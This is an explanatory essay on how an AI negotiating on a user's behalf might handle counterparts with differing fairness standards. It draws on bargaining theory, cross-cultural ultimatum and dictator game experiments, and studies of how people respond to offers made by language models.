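# How an AI negotiator should handle a counterpart with a different fairness standard

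## Bargaining and the standards of fairness people apply to it

Bargaining is how two parties who could both gain from a deal settle its terms. Some people now have an AI assistant exchange offers and messages for them. The *user* is the person the assistant negotiates for, and the *counterpart* is the person or AI agent on the other side. An old difficulty arises when the assistant makes an offer that the user thinks is reasonable but the counterpart rejects as unfair. Both may be sincere but hold different *fairness standards*, which are rules for judging what division of the gains is fair.

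In economics, a party's *outside option* is what it gets if there is no deal. Its *reservation price* is the most it will pay as a buyer or the least it will take as a seller. Suppose the owner of a bicycle will take no less than 60 and a buyer will pay no more than 100. Every price from 60 to 100 leaves both at least as well off as no sale, so these prices make up the *range of possible agreement*. The width of the range, 40, is the *surplus*, which is what a deal yields beyond the two outside options together. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) points out that parties who keep their reservation prices private cannot know at the outset how wide the range is, or whether there is one.

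### Dividing a fee of 1,000

The running example is a designer, who is the user, and a translator who have produced a brochure together for a joint fee of 1,000. The designer worked 30 hours and the translator 20. If they cannot agree on how to split the fee, the client will buy their work separately, paying the designer 200 and the translator 100. The surplus from agreeing is therefore 700, and any split that gives the designer between 200 and 900 leaves neither party worse off than if they had failed to agree.

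Self-interest rules out divisions outside that range but leaves open which one inside it the parties will choose. Suppose each party writes a demand on a slip of paper. If the two demands total 1,000 or less, both get what they wrote; otherwise both fall back on their outside options. A designer who expects the translator to write 750 does best to write 250, and one who expects 150 does best to write 850. Every pair of demands within the range that totals exactly 1,000 is stable, because neither party could do better by changing only its own demand.

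Game theorists can predict a single division of a sum by specifying the bargaining procedure. In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a division and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept even the smallest amount, so the proposer could keep nearly everything. If the players instead take turns making offers while the sum shrinks a little each round, theory predicts that two equally patient and purely selfish players will split it almost evenly. Both predictions depend on who can make or answer offers at each stage and on how much the players lose by waiting, but not on what either player did to earn the money.

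Some bargainers divide money unequally when their contributions or the prices they were paid differ. *Fairness motivation in bargaining* (Birkeland and Tungodden, 2013) reports an experiment in which participants typed out a text and a random draw set a high or low price for their words. Pairs then took turns making offers over their combined earnings, which lost 4 percent of their value each round. In all 15 cases where the two had typed the same amount at the same price, they split the money equally. In the 97 cases where output or price differed, 51 percent ended in an unequal division. Talks ran past five rounds in 22 of those 97 cases and in one of the 15, but the second group is so small that this difference is suggestive at best. Almost all the participants said afterwards that an unequal division was justifiable when contributions or prices differed, but about half of the pairs with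 such differences settled at or near an even split.

Three standards come readily to mind for the brochure. *Equal shares* splits the total in half. *Equal gains* gives each party the value of its outside option plus half the surplus. *Shares by contribution* divides the fee in proportion to work done, measured here in hours.

| Standard | Designer gets | Translator gets | Designer's gain | Translator's gain |
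|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 500 | 500 | 300 | 400 |
| Equal gains | 550 | 450 | 350 | 350 |
| Shares by contribution | 600 | 400 | 400 | 300 |

The designer does best under shares by contribution and the translator under equal shares. Had both worked 25 hours and had the same outside option, all three standards would have given them 500 each. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that impartial standards agree when the parties' positions are symmetrical, but can recommend different deals when they are not. The parties may then disagree over which principle should select the deal. Stastny and colleagues had in mind companies that train negotiating systems separately and deploy them without coordinating, and so discover the mismatch only once the systems meet.

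Some demands cannot be defended under any impartial standard of fairness. Stastny and colleagues give the example of two possible deals, one worth 15 to the first party and 10 to the second, and the other worth 1 and 11. The second party prefers the second deal because it gains one unit. But that deal has a lower total, is less equal and leaves the worst-off party with less, and no impartial rule would recommend it.

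### Equal gains and Nash's solution

Equal gains have a special standing in bargaining theory. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two rational bargainers should expect if they are equally skilled and know each other's preferences. He set four conditions for an answer. The parties should not settle for a deal when another would be better for both. If their positions are mirror images, they should gain equally. Removing options they did not choose should not change their agreement. The units used to measure each party's satisfaction should not affect the outcome. Nash proved that the only outcome that meets these conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains.

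If the designer receives x, the product is (x − 200) × (900 − x), which peaks at 350 × 350 = 122,500 when x = 550. Equal shares and shares by contribution both yield 120,000. So if each extra unit of money is worth as much to each party as the one before, Nash's solution gives them equal gains in money.

The split changes if the condition about money fails. Suppose the designer is short of cash and cares far more about the first hundred than the fifth, so that the satisfaction from a gain g grows with its square root. The product is then √g × (700 − g), which peaks at a gain of about 233. The designer now gets 433 and the translator 567. Someone who badly needs a deal gets less, which is a plausible prediction of how bargaining goes but much harder to defend as a rule of fairness.

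Theorists have also questioned the condition about disappearing options. If the client forbade the designer to take more than 600, Nash's answer would stay at 550, because that division is still available. A rival rule by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Under the cap, it would give the designer only about 455. An assistant that proposes equal gains therefore has a respectable argument for doing so, but it cannot present the figure as mathematically neutral, since a counterpart may reject one of the assumptions.

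### Need, custom and market price

Other standards depend on facts that are not in the table. Under a standard of *need*, a translator with rent due and no other income this month could ask for more than half. Under *custom*, the designer could claim 667 if the lead contractor in their trade normally takes two thirds. Under *market price*, if an hour of design sells for 16 and an hour of translation for 26, the division is 480 to 520, and the translator gets more despite having worked fewer hours. Even "contribution" is ambiguous, because it can mean the time someone put in or what that time would have sold for.

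Custom and market price often conflict when demand jumps. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, surveyed people by telephone about such cases. In one, a hardware store that has been selling snow shovels for 15 dollars raises the price to 20 the morning after a snowstorm. According to a McGraw Hill teaching sheet adapted from the study, 82 percent of respondents called this unfair. But respondents found it acceptable for a firm to raise prices when its profits were threatened, and to keep prices the same when its costs fell. They treated the usual terms as a baseline and objected when a firm used a shortage to depart from them.

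The baseline can shift. *What Makes a Price Fair?* found in an experiment that buyers used to high market prices were more likely to regard high prices as fair than buyers used to low ones. Two people can therefore appeal to the normal price in good faith and have different numbers in mind.

### How many standards one society holds

An assistant would need to learn only one fairness standard if most people in a society shared it. *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people share a standard, using a very uniform group of 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school. Each student received 300 kroner, roughly 50 dollars, and could invest up to 200 in each of two games. A random draw decided whether a student's investments doubled or quadrupled. The students then learned what an anonymous partner had invested and earned, and each proposed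 a division of the pair's total income. Chance decided which partner's proposal counted, and the other partner could not refuse it.

If a student turns an investment of 100 into 200 and a partner turns 200 into 800, a strict egalitarian would give each of them 500. A libertarian, as the researchers use the word, would let each keep what their own investment earned, 200 and 800. A liberal egalitarian holds people responsible for their choices but not for their luck, and so would divide the 1,000 in proportion to the sums invested, 333 to 667.

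A single offer does not show which of these standards a student believed in, because most students also favoured themselves. The average offer was 27 percent of the total, and 75 of the 96 students offered less than any of the three standards would require. Cappelen and colleagues therefore modelled the share a person considers fair separately from the weight that person gives to fairness against money. In their model, a student keeps the fair share plus an extra amount, which shrinks as the weight on fairness grows. For a given student, the extra amount is always the same fraction of the total, but the fair share changes with investments and luck in a different way under each standard. How a student's offers change across situations is therefore evidence of the student's standard.

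The researchers estimated that 43.5 percent of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1 percent liberal egalitarians and 18.4 percent libertarians. The margins of error are wide enough that either of the two larger groups could be the largest, but leaving out any of the three standards made the model fit much worse. The students also varied widely in how much weight they gave fairness. About 35 percent cared so little about it that their most common choice was to offer nothing, and another 35 percent acted mostly in line with their own standard.

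Cappelen and colleagues also looked for *opportunists*, people who hold no standard and assert whichever one pays them most. An opportunist could have justified taking 59 percent on average in situations where the standards conflict, and 50 percent where they agree. The students kept 73 percent where the standards conflict and 71 percent where they agree, a difference that chance could easily produce. This is good evidence that most of them were not choosing whichever standard paid best. But they had no need to, since their partners could not refuse. A negotiator who must persuade the other side has a stronger motive to pick a convenient standard.

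Views of fairness also vary among the general public. In *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2016) asked nationally representative samples of 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians whether to redistribute six dollars between two online workers, one of whom had been due to receive all of it. For some participants, a lottery had determined which worker would get the money; for others, higher productivity had. The researchers estimated from these choices that 37.5 percent of the Americans accepted inequality that came from productivity but not from luck, 29.4 percent accepted both and 15.3 percent accepted neither. The participants had no money of their own at stake, so self-interest cannot explain the differences. The mix of views was different in Norway, but no single view had a majority in either country's sample. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås,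 Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) later found that the mix also varies across 60 countries.

### When fair shares add up to more than the whole

Suppose a designer and a translator are dividing 1,000. The designer believes in shares by contribution and thinks 600 is a fair share for the designer, while the translator believes in equal shares and expects 500. These claims add up to 1,100, so any deal gives at least one of them less than they think is fair. Birkeland and Tungodden proved that if two such people care enough about fairness, no deal exists that both prefer to walking away.

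In Birkeland and Tungodden's illustrative model, a party who receives a share x of the total and considers a share s fair has a satisfaction of x − β(x − s)², where β is the weight on fairness. If β is 8 and the two parties consider 80 and 75 percent of the total fair for themselves, they will refuse anything below 54 and 50 percent respectively. These minimums add up to more than the total, so no deal is possible. Birkeland and Tungodden consider a weight of 8 realistic because earlier experiments yield average estimates of 6.0 and 7.7 on the same scale.

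The brochure is a milder case. With the same β, and with outside options of 200 and 100 if talks break down, the designer refuses anything below about 430 and the translator anything below about 330. The designer's possible share, which ran from 200 to 900 for purely selfish parties, now runs from 430 to 670, a range that still includes all three divisions in the table. On these assumptions, β would have to reach about 140 before the deal became impossible. A modest gap between two sincere standards narrows the range of possible agreements but does not eliminate it, so when talks fail over such a gap, the cause is probably something else, such as a misjudgement of how far the other side would go.

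### Three reasons to refuse the same offer

Suppose the assistant proposes equal gains, 550 to 450, and the translator replies that anything under 500 is unfair. If the translator believes in equal shares, the disagreement is about principle, and more facts about hours or outside options will not resolve it.

But the translator may accept equal gains as the standard and disagree about the facts. If another client has just offered 200 for the translation, the translator's outside option is 200 rather than 100. The surplus is then 600, and splitting it equally leaves each side with 500. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden draw the same distinction between standards and facts when they study attitudes to inequality. Two people who both think that productivity deserves a reward and luck does not will still judge a pay gap differently if one attributes it to productivity and the other to luck. Showing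 the other client's offer can settle this kind of disagreement.

The translator may also be content with 450 and be asking for 500 because asking carries little risk. Of the three standards in the table, equal shares pays the translator the most, so a sincere egalitarian and an opportunist would both argue for it. One refusal is not enough evidence to tell them apart. High demands do not prove that a negotiator is acting on principle. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 price negotiations among five leading language models, and the most successful model opened far from its own limit and then conceded in measured steps. It won the largest share of the surplus and closed the most deals. A cautious model that conceded readily did worst as a buyer on both measures.

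## What ultimatum games show about fairness across societies

A responder who rejects an offer in an ultimatum game gives up money, so the rejection is better evidence of what that person considers fair than a complaint in a negotiation, where a counterpart can call an offer unfair without giving anything up. Researchers have played the game with students, foragers, herders and farmers around the world, recording how much proposers offer and the smallest offers responders accept.

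### Students in different countries

*Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues, 1991) reports two experiments with students in those cities, one using a market and the other the ultimatum game. Students behaved similarly in the market in all four cities, but ultimatum offers were highest in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana, lower in Tokyo, and lowest in Jerusalem. Because the market results matched, Roth and colleagues concluded that differences in language, currency or experimenter had not caused the gap in offers. They also doubted that some cities had tougher bargainers, since tough bargaining should produce more rejections as well as lower offers. They thought instead that students in the four cities had different ideas of a reasonable offer.

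Cross-country comparisons usually draw on one city per country. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, point out that nobody had checked whether Pittsburgh differs more from Jerusalem than from New York. The doubt is serious because Roth and colleagues found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, while Buchan, Croson and Johnson (1999) found the reverse.

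Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled 75 ultimatum game results from 37 papers, covering 25 countries. On average, proposers offered 40 percent of the sum and responders rejected 16 percent of offers. The average offer in a single experiment ranged from 26 to 58 percent, and the rejection rate from 0 to 40 percent. Larger sums made rejections rarer but had little effect on the share offered. That share fell by less than six percentage points from the smallest sum in the data to the largest, which was nearly a fifth of a year's income per head.

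The researchers then sorted the results into eight regions. After adjusting for differences in how the experiments were run, they found no significant regional differences in what proposers offered. But compared with responders in the eastern United States, those in Asia rejected the same offer about 13 percentage points more often, and those in the western United States about 7 points less often. The Asian estimate is imprecise, and "Asia" here combines Japan and Indonesia with Mongolia and Papua New Guinea. Rejection rates also differed within the United States, so a gap between countries is not necessarily cultural.

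National measures of income, inequality, individualism, trust, acceptance of unequal power and attitudes to competition did not predict offers or rejections. Proposers did offer less in countries where surveys found more respect for authority, but with so many measures tested, one such result could easily be a coincidence.

### Fifteen small-scale societies

Students from different countries may be more alike than the general populations of those countries. Henrich (2000) ran the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga, who farm forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon, and found that they offered far less than students usually do. A group of anthropologists and economists then investigated whether the Machiguenga were unusual.

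Henrich, Boyd and colleagues' first report, *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), covers 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries, including foragers, herders and farmers. Players divided a sum worth a day or two's local wages. In most experiments they did not know who their partners were, and the researchers left out anyone who did not seem to understand the rules.

Average offers ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga to 58 percent among the Lamalera, who hunt whales from an Indonesian island. Averages in industrial societies are typically close to 44 percent. The most common offer also varied, from 15 to 50 percent, whereas students nearly everywhere most often offer half. The table shows eight of the societies, with slightly revised figures from *'Economic Man' in Cross-cultural Perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005).

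| Society | Average offer | Offers rejected | Rejected when the offer was 20 percent or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera (Indonesia) | 57% | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Orma (Kenya) | 44% | 2 of 56 | no such offers |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
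| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |

The Lamalera rejections need a caveat. Real Lamalera proposers were too generous to make low offers, so the researcher invented the ones that responders saw.

Tsimane, Machiguenga and Hadza proposers all offered less than students do, but low offers were risky only among the Hadza. Almost half of the Tsimane offers were for 30 percent of the sum or less, and more than three quarters of the Machiguenga offers were below 30 percent, yet responders in the two societies together rejected only one of 91 offers. Hadza proposers also made many low offers, but responders rejected 24 percent of all offers and 43 percent of those at or below a fifth of the sum.

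The Au and Gnau rejected offers above half about as often as offers below half, which students in earlier experiments had rarely done. Economists call an offer of more than half *hyper-fair*. A responder who wanted only money would always accept one, and so would a responder who objected only to getting less than the proposer.

### Explanations from everyday life

Henrich and colleagues suggest that players who faced an unfamiliar game looked for something similar in their own lives. Among the Au and Gnau, someone who accepts a gift, even an unsolicited one, must repay it at a time the giver chooses. A large gift also puts the recipient in a subordinate position. People there often turn down very large gifts because they worry about what the giver will want later, and a stranger's offer of most of the money may have raised the same worry.

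The Hadza share meat widely, but many hunters look for ways to avoid it and share only because they fear gossip and exclusion. One ethnographer calls the practice "tolerated theft". Low offers and frequent rejections would fit a society where people share under pressure. An Aché hunter, by contrast, often leaves his kill at the edge of camp and says that he caught nothing. Others then find the meat and divide it carefully among everyone. Aché proposers mostly offered close to half even though no responder rejected an offer.

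These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results, and someone who knows a society well can probably find a custom to match either high or low offers. The evidence from the Orma is better because the players themselves compared the game to a local custom. They played a different game, in which each player could pay into a common pot that the experimenter enlarged and shared out equally. The Orma quickly named it after *harambee*, the village collections that pay for schools and roads, and contributed 58 percent of their money.

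Henrich and colleagues also looked for a pattern across all the societies. They ranked each one on *market integration* (how much people rely on buying and selling in daily life) and *payoffs to cooperation* (how much people gain by producing things with others outside the family). Machiguenga and Tsimane families are almost self-sufficient, so they rank lowest on payoffs to cooperation. The Lamalera rank high because crewing a whaling canoe takes a dozen or more people, who must then agree on how to share the catch. The researchers reasoned that regular trade would similarly give people practice in dealing with strangers on fair terms.

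They tested the idea with a regression, which finds the combination of the two rankings that best predicts the average offer. Societies that ranked higher on either measure made higher offers, and the two rankings together explained 68 percent of the variance in average offers. An individual's sex, age and relative wealth did not predict that person's offer.

The 68 percent figure describes only differences between societies, not differences among people within them. It also comes from a small number of averages and from rankings the researchers made themselves. Some societies do not fit the pattern well. In the 2005 paper, the Orma and the Kazakhs of Mongolia have identical scores on both measures, but the Orma offered 44 percent on average and the Kazakhs 36 percent. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since people who already share readily with strangers may find it easier to trade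 with them.

### Small samples and differences within a society

Some of the averages depend on very few people. The Kazakh figure comes from ten pairs. Among the Quichua of Ecuador, recorded rejections went from two of 13 offers in the 2001 report to none of 14 in the 2005 report. Among the Achuar, also of Ecuador, they went from none of 16 to two of 15. In samples this small, such corrections change whether a society appears to reject offers at all.

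Communities within one society can also differ as much as separate societies do. Hadza proposers offered 40 percent on average in a large camp and 27 percent in smaller ones. This 13-point gap is about two fifths of the full range of average offers across the project. An assistant that had learned a single Hadza standard from the large camp would have been wrong about the smaller ones. Among the Sangu of Tanzania, farmers and herders made almost identical offers, but the farmers rejected five out of 20 and the herders one out of 20.

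Another objection is that players must divide money they did not earn with someone they cannot see, for no stated reason. If they make sense of this by treating the money as a gift or a hunter's catch, their behaviour reflects whichever custom the game brought to mind. An Au responder who refuses a large gift from a stranger might accept a high wage. The experiments are therefore better as evidence that standards vary than as a guide to what people in a given society will consider fair in a business deal.

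### Fairness or fear of rejection

A proposer who offers 40 percent may consider that fair, or may expect the responder to reject anything less. Suppose a proposer believes that an offer of 40 percent is certain to be accepted and that an offer of 10 percent has a two-thirds chance. Offering 40 percent leaves the proposer with 60 percent for sure, and offering 10 percent leaves an average of 60 percent (two-thirds of 90). A purely selfish proposer who dislikes risk would therefore offer 40 percent.

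In the 2005 paper, Henrich and colleagues used responders' behaviour to estimate which offer would have earned proposers the most in each society. The average offer was higher than this estimate in every society where they could calculate it, and clearly higher in about half of them. The Hadza and the Sangu farmers came closest to earning the most they could.

Ordinary risk aversion does not convincingly explain the rest. For it to explain the offers of Shona proposers in Zimbabwe, the least extreme case, they would have had to value an even chance of winning nine dollars at only four cents. When the researchers offered real gambles to Mapuche players in Chile and to the Sangu, both groups preferred taking risks.

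But caution could account for offers that look generous, because proposers did not know how often responders would reject a given offer. The researchers resampled their data 1,000 times to produce a range of beliefs a proposer might reasonably have held about those rejection rates. In six groups, the average offer was a little above the best offer under even the most pessimistic of these beliefs. The Machiguenga, for example, offered 26 percent on average, when the best offer under the most pessimistic belief was 25 percent.

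The *dictator game* helps separate concern for fairness from fear of rejection, because the other player must accept whatever division the proposer chooses. On average, Orma dictators gave 31 percent, Hadza dictators 20 percent and Tsimane dictators 32 percent. These gifts were between 60 and 86 percent as large as the same groups' ultimatum offers, so most of what proposers offered did not depend on the threat of rejection. But *Fear of rejection or concern for fairness* reports an experiment in which proposers knew the smallest amount their responder would accept, and a high percentage of the offers were close to that minimum. Both motives matter, and an offer alone does not show how much each contributed. Rejections are easier to interpret, because a responder who turns down money has no rejection to fear.

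### When Malaysian Chinese and British players meet

In most of these experiments both players came from the same community. A few researchers have paired people from different countries, which is closer to what an assistant will face.

For *An Economic Anatomy of Culture* (2005), Chuah, Hoffmann and colleagues recruited 366 Malaysian Chinese and British players in Kuala Lumpur and at four British universities. Each pair divided 20 ringgit or 10 pounds. In some sessions everyone had the same nationality, and in others the players knew their partner came from the other national group.

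*Do cultures clash?* (Chuah, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2007) reports on ultimatum games that Malaysian Chinese and British players played within their own group and against each other. Across both kinds of session, Malaysian Chinese proposers offered 46.3 percent on average and British proposers 44.2 percent, a small difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Malaysian Chinese responders rejected 11.6 percent of offers and British responders 12.4 percent, which is no real difference. The paper reports that the two groups behaved differently in both kinds of session, so players did not simply switch to the other side's habits. The averages do not show whether anyone moved part of the way, because they combine the two kinds of session.

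### When Egyptian and German players meet

For *Sharing norms and negotiations across cultures*, Lange, Miniesy and colleagues (2023) recruited 592 students in Cairo and Hamburg and told each one the country and sex of their partner. The students divided 100 tokens, worth 5 euros in Hamburg and 90 Egyptian pounds in Cairo. They first acted as dictators and then made an ultimatum offer. Finally, they marked whether they would accept each possible offer from 0 to 100, in steps of ten.

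In the dictator game, where the partner could not reject the offer, the Egyptians gave 42 tokens on average and the Germans 31. In the ultimatum game, where the partner could reject it, the German average rose to 41 and the Egyptian average to 43. Although the two groups made similar ultimatum offers, the Egyptians offered about what they would have given anyway, while about a quarter of the average German offer was a response to the risk of rejection.

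Germans and Egyptians both offered more to people from the other country than to people from their own. Averaged over men and women, Germans offered 39 tokens to Germans and 43 to Egyptians, and Egyptians offered 41 to Egyptians and 46 to Germans. Gaps of this size are close to what chance could produce with 148 offers in each group. German women adjusted their offers most clearly. As dictators, they gave Egyptian men only 29 tokens and German men 41, but they offered Egyptian men 41 when those men could reject the offer.

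The students also guessed what their partners would give, and earned a bonus for guessing correctly. In the dictator game, German men expected 24 tokens from Egyptian men but got 43. Egyptian men expected 41 from German men but got 25. In a negotiation, the Germans would have prepared for a much harder opponent than they met, and the Egyptians for a much softer one. Egyptians guessed almost exactly what other Egyptians would give. Lange and colleagues interpret the low German guesses as prejudice against Egyptian men.

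The responders' choices show that people outside small-scale societies also turn down generous offers. In the researchers' statistical model, about 93 percent of German men and 76 percent of Egyptian men accept an even split. As offers rose above half, German acceptance hardly changed, but Egyptian acceptance fell. Only 61 percent of Egyptian men and 66 percent of Egyptian women said they would accept the entire sum. Egyptian responders rejected such offers from Germans as well as from other Egyptians. The Egyptian participants were middle-class students at a private university, and Lange and colleagues suggest that they did not want to feel indebted to the proposer, even an anonymous one.

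There are reasons not to read too much into the rejection of generous offers. Few students gave away more than half of the tokens as dictators, so a responder could expect to lose little by marking very high offers for rejection. Someone who offers a stranger everything may also seem confused or insincere. For moderately generous offers, acceptance falls by only three or four percentage points for each extra tenth of the sum.

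### When French and Indian players meet

In *Interpersonal comparisons of utility in bargaining* (Boarini, Laslier and Robin, 2009), proposers could learn over six rounds, each with a new partner, whereas the students in Cairo and Hamburg never learned how their partners had responded. The sessions linked classrooms in Grenoble and Delhi by internet chat. Players also had a concrete reason to disagree about what "equal" means.

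Each pair divided 10 dollars, which the players would receive in their own currency. A dollar bought four or five times as much in India as in France. The players knew this because the instructions listed average incomes and the prices of things like coffee and cinema tickets in both countries.

Three standards of fairness lead to different divisions. Splitting the dollars equally would give each player 5. Compensating the Indian player for being poorer would give that player more than 5. Equalizing purchasing power would give the Indian player only about 2, because 2 dollars in Delhi bought as much as 8 in Grenoble.

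| Proposer and responder | Average offer, all rounds | Offers rejected | Average offer, sixth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to French | $3.48 | 22.5% | $3.70 |
| Indian to French | $3.92 | 20.0% | $3.87 |
| Indian to Indian | $3.53 | 9.4% | $2.98 |
| French to Indian | $2.63 | 12.2% | $2.37 |

First-round offers were fairly similar in all four pairings of French and Indian players, ranging from about 3.30 to 4 dollars. After a rejection, proposers raised their next offer in 71 of 94 cases and never lowered it. After an acceptance, they lowered it 37 percent of the time. French responders rejected more than half of the offers below 3 dollars, while Indian responders rejected a quarter or fewer. As a result, both French and Indian proposers lowered their offers to Indian responders over the six rounds, while offers to French responders stayed about the same.

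Boarini and colleagues conclude that the players were trying to equalise purchasing power. The French proposers' final average offer of 2.37 dollars is close to the 2 dollars that would do this. But Indian proposers would have had to offer French responders about 8 dollars, and they offered less than 4 on average, with only three of their 180 offers above 5. Indian responders also accepted low offers from other Indians, even though a dollar was worth the same to both players. A simpler explanation is that 10 dollars was a larger sum in Delhi, so rejecting an offer cost more there, and that proposers gradually discovered how little they could offer.

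These proposers adjusted their offers to what responders would tolerate, which may be well below what responders consider fair. Whether an assistant should use this knowledge against someone is a separate question about what it owes the other party.

In an older experiment, proposers started from whichever version of equality, equal tokens or equal money, paid them better. As Boarini and colleagues describe it, Kagel, Kim and Moser (1996) had players divide tokens that were worth more money to one player than to the other. When the tokens were worth more to the proposer, proposers began by offering about half of them, which left the responder with much less money. Responders rejected 53 percent of offers, and proposers then raised them. When the tokens were worth more to the responder, proposers offered about 25 out of 100, which gave both players equal money. These proposers needed the responder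 to accept their offer, unlike the Norwegian students whom Cappelen and colleagues studied.

### Negotiating over several issues

An ultimatum game has one issue and no conversation. Most negotiations have several issues, and the parties can create value by trading one for another. The designer of the brochure may care most about whose name appears first, and the translator about being paid this week. Each can then give way on the point that matters less to them. They may also want the same deadline without realising it.

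Brett and Okumura (1998), in *Inter and Intra-Cultural Negotiation*, studied how well pairs find such trades. They compared 30 simulated negotiations between an American and a Japanese negotiator with 47 between two Americans and 18 between two Japanese. The mixed pairs achieved lower joint gains, meaning their deals were worth less to the two sides combined. They understood less about each other's priorities and about the value of an issue on which both sides wanted the same thing. They also made less use of information about priorities, even when it was available.

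This kind of loss does not depend on which fairness standard the parties adopt. If the designer and the translator never discover that they want different things, splitting the fee by the translator's preferred rule will not recover the gains they missed. Brett (2000), in *Culture and Negotiation*, concludes that negotiators from different cultures can still reach good deals if they are motivated to look for information and flexible about how they search for it. An assistant could ask directly what matters most to the counterpart and, if the counterpart doesn't answer, propose two different packages and see which one they prefer.

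### From group averages to one counterpart

The Au, Gnau and Egyptian results show that a very generous offer can fail, so an assistant that makes one risks losing the deal as well as having its user overpay. If the assistant opened by offering the translator 800 of the 1,000, the translator might wonder what the designer wanted in return. Giving a reason, such as an urgent need to close the deal, might remove the suspicion, though none of these experiments tested that. The danger appears small for moderately generous offers.

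Looking up what people from the counterpart's country usually offer would also do little to help the assistant, as the British and Malaysian Chinese results show. The two averages differed by 2.1 percentage points, which would be 21 on the brochure fee. Individual offers typically differed from their group's average by about four times as much. If one proposer were picked at random from each group, the Malaysian Chinese proposer would have made the higher offer about 59 percent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50 percent by chance.

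Knowing a person's general outlook improves the prediction only slightly. The players in that experiment also answered more than 200 questions about politics, religion, work and family. Chuah and colleagues condensed the answers into 19 attitudes, and the two nationalities differed on 11 of them. Less religious players offered somewhat more, and players more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging offered somewhat less. The attitudes that best predicted offers explained only about 12 percent of the variation among individuals. The proposers in Grenoble and Delhi learned more from a few acceptances and rejections, but only about what responders would accept.

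## How people respond to offers made by a machine

The students in Cairo and Hamburg knew that their offers came from other people, who would lose money if the students rejected them. When someone bargains with an AI assistant, a machine chooses the offer but its user receives the money. The counterpart may hold the assistant to a different standard than a person, and experimental results conflict on the direction of the difference.

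### Low offers from computers and language models

In an early experiment, people accepted low offers more often from a computer than from a person. Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, scanned the brains of 19 people while they responded to proposed divisions of 10 dollars. Each participant saw ten offers that supposedly came from people they had just met, and the same ten from a computer. Half of the offers were even splits, and the rest gave the participant between 1 and 3 dollars. Participants accepted every even split, but they rejected offers of 1 or 2 dollars significantly more often when they thought a person had made them. Unfair offers from people also produced more activity than those from the computer in the anterior insula, which other studies link to anger and disgust. However, *Social Influences on Inequity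 Aversion in Children* points out that participants still rejected many of the computer's unequal offers, even though no human partner would have received the larger share.

Two recent experiments found the opposite. In *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* (Borthakur, Diep and Plaks, 2025), participants in a 21-round ultimatum game rejected disadvantageous offers more often from an AI than from a person, and reported more negative feelings about the AI's offers.

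Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to an assistant's in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. In their main experiment, 2,905 people played five games in which ChatGPT could decide for one of the two players, and both players' earnings depended on the result. In the ultimatum game, responders named the smallest offer out of 10 they would accept. The average was 4.12 when a person made the offer and 4.17 when ChatGPT did.

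People in this experiment would accept practically the same minimum offer from a model as from a person. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is tiny. On the brochure fee of 1,000 it would come to 5, whereas individual responders typically differed from the average by about 150.

### What people consider appropriate

A minimum demand reflects both what someone thinks is fair and how much money they will give up over it. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) tried to measure the fairness standard alone, in two experiments with 2,658 people in total. They used a method devised by Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber. Participants rate how socially appropriate an action is, from "very inappropriate" to "very appropriate", and earn a bonus if a randomly chosen rating matches the one most other participants gave. They therefore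 have a reason to report what they believe most people think, even if they privately disagree.

In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated how appropriate each way was for a dictator to divide 10 pounds. Some read that a participant had chosen the division, and others that the participant had delegated the choice to a language model. Both groups considered an even split the most appropriate. But for every gift from 0 to 7 pounds, the model's choice was rated lower than the same choice by a person. The gap was 0.21 for a gift of 4 pounds and 0.20 for an even split, on a scale with four ratings from −1 to 1, spaced 0.67 apart. A gap of that size would result if three in ten people lowered their rating by one step. There was no clear difference for gifts of 8 pounds or more.

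Stinginess can't explain the drop for even splits, so some participants probably thought that others would disapprove of letting a machine decide, whatever it chose.

In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it would be to reject each possible offer in an ultimatum game. The table shows how their ratings changed when a model replaced one of the two people. A positive number means rejection seemed more appropriate.

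| Offer out of 10 | Model makes the offer, person rejects it | Person makes the offer, model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| 2 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| 4 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| 5 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| 6 | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| 8 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| 10 | +0.17 | −0.01 |

Overall, participants judged it more appropriate to reject a model's offers than a person's. But the difference was statistically clear only for offers above half, not for low offers.

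Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people see a very generous offer from a model as unfair to the person whose money it is giving away. Participants may also have thought such an offer looked like a malfunction. Either explanation gives an assistant another reason to avoid the hyper-fair offers that many Egyptian students turned down. People may act differently with real money, though. Borthakur and colleagues found that participants rejected advantageous offers less often when the offers came from an AI.

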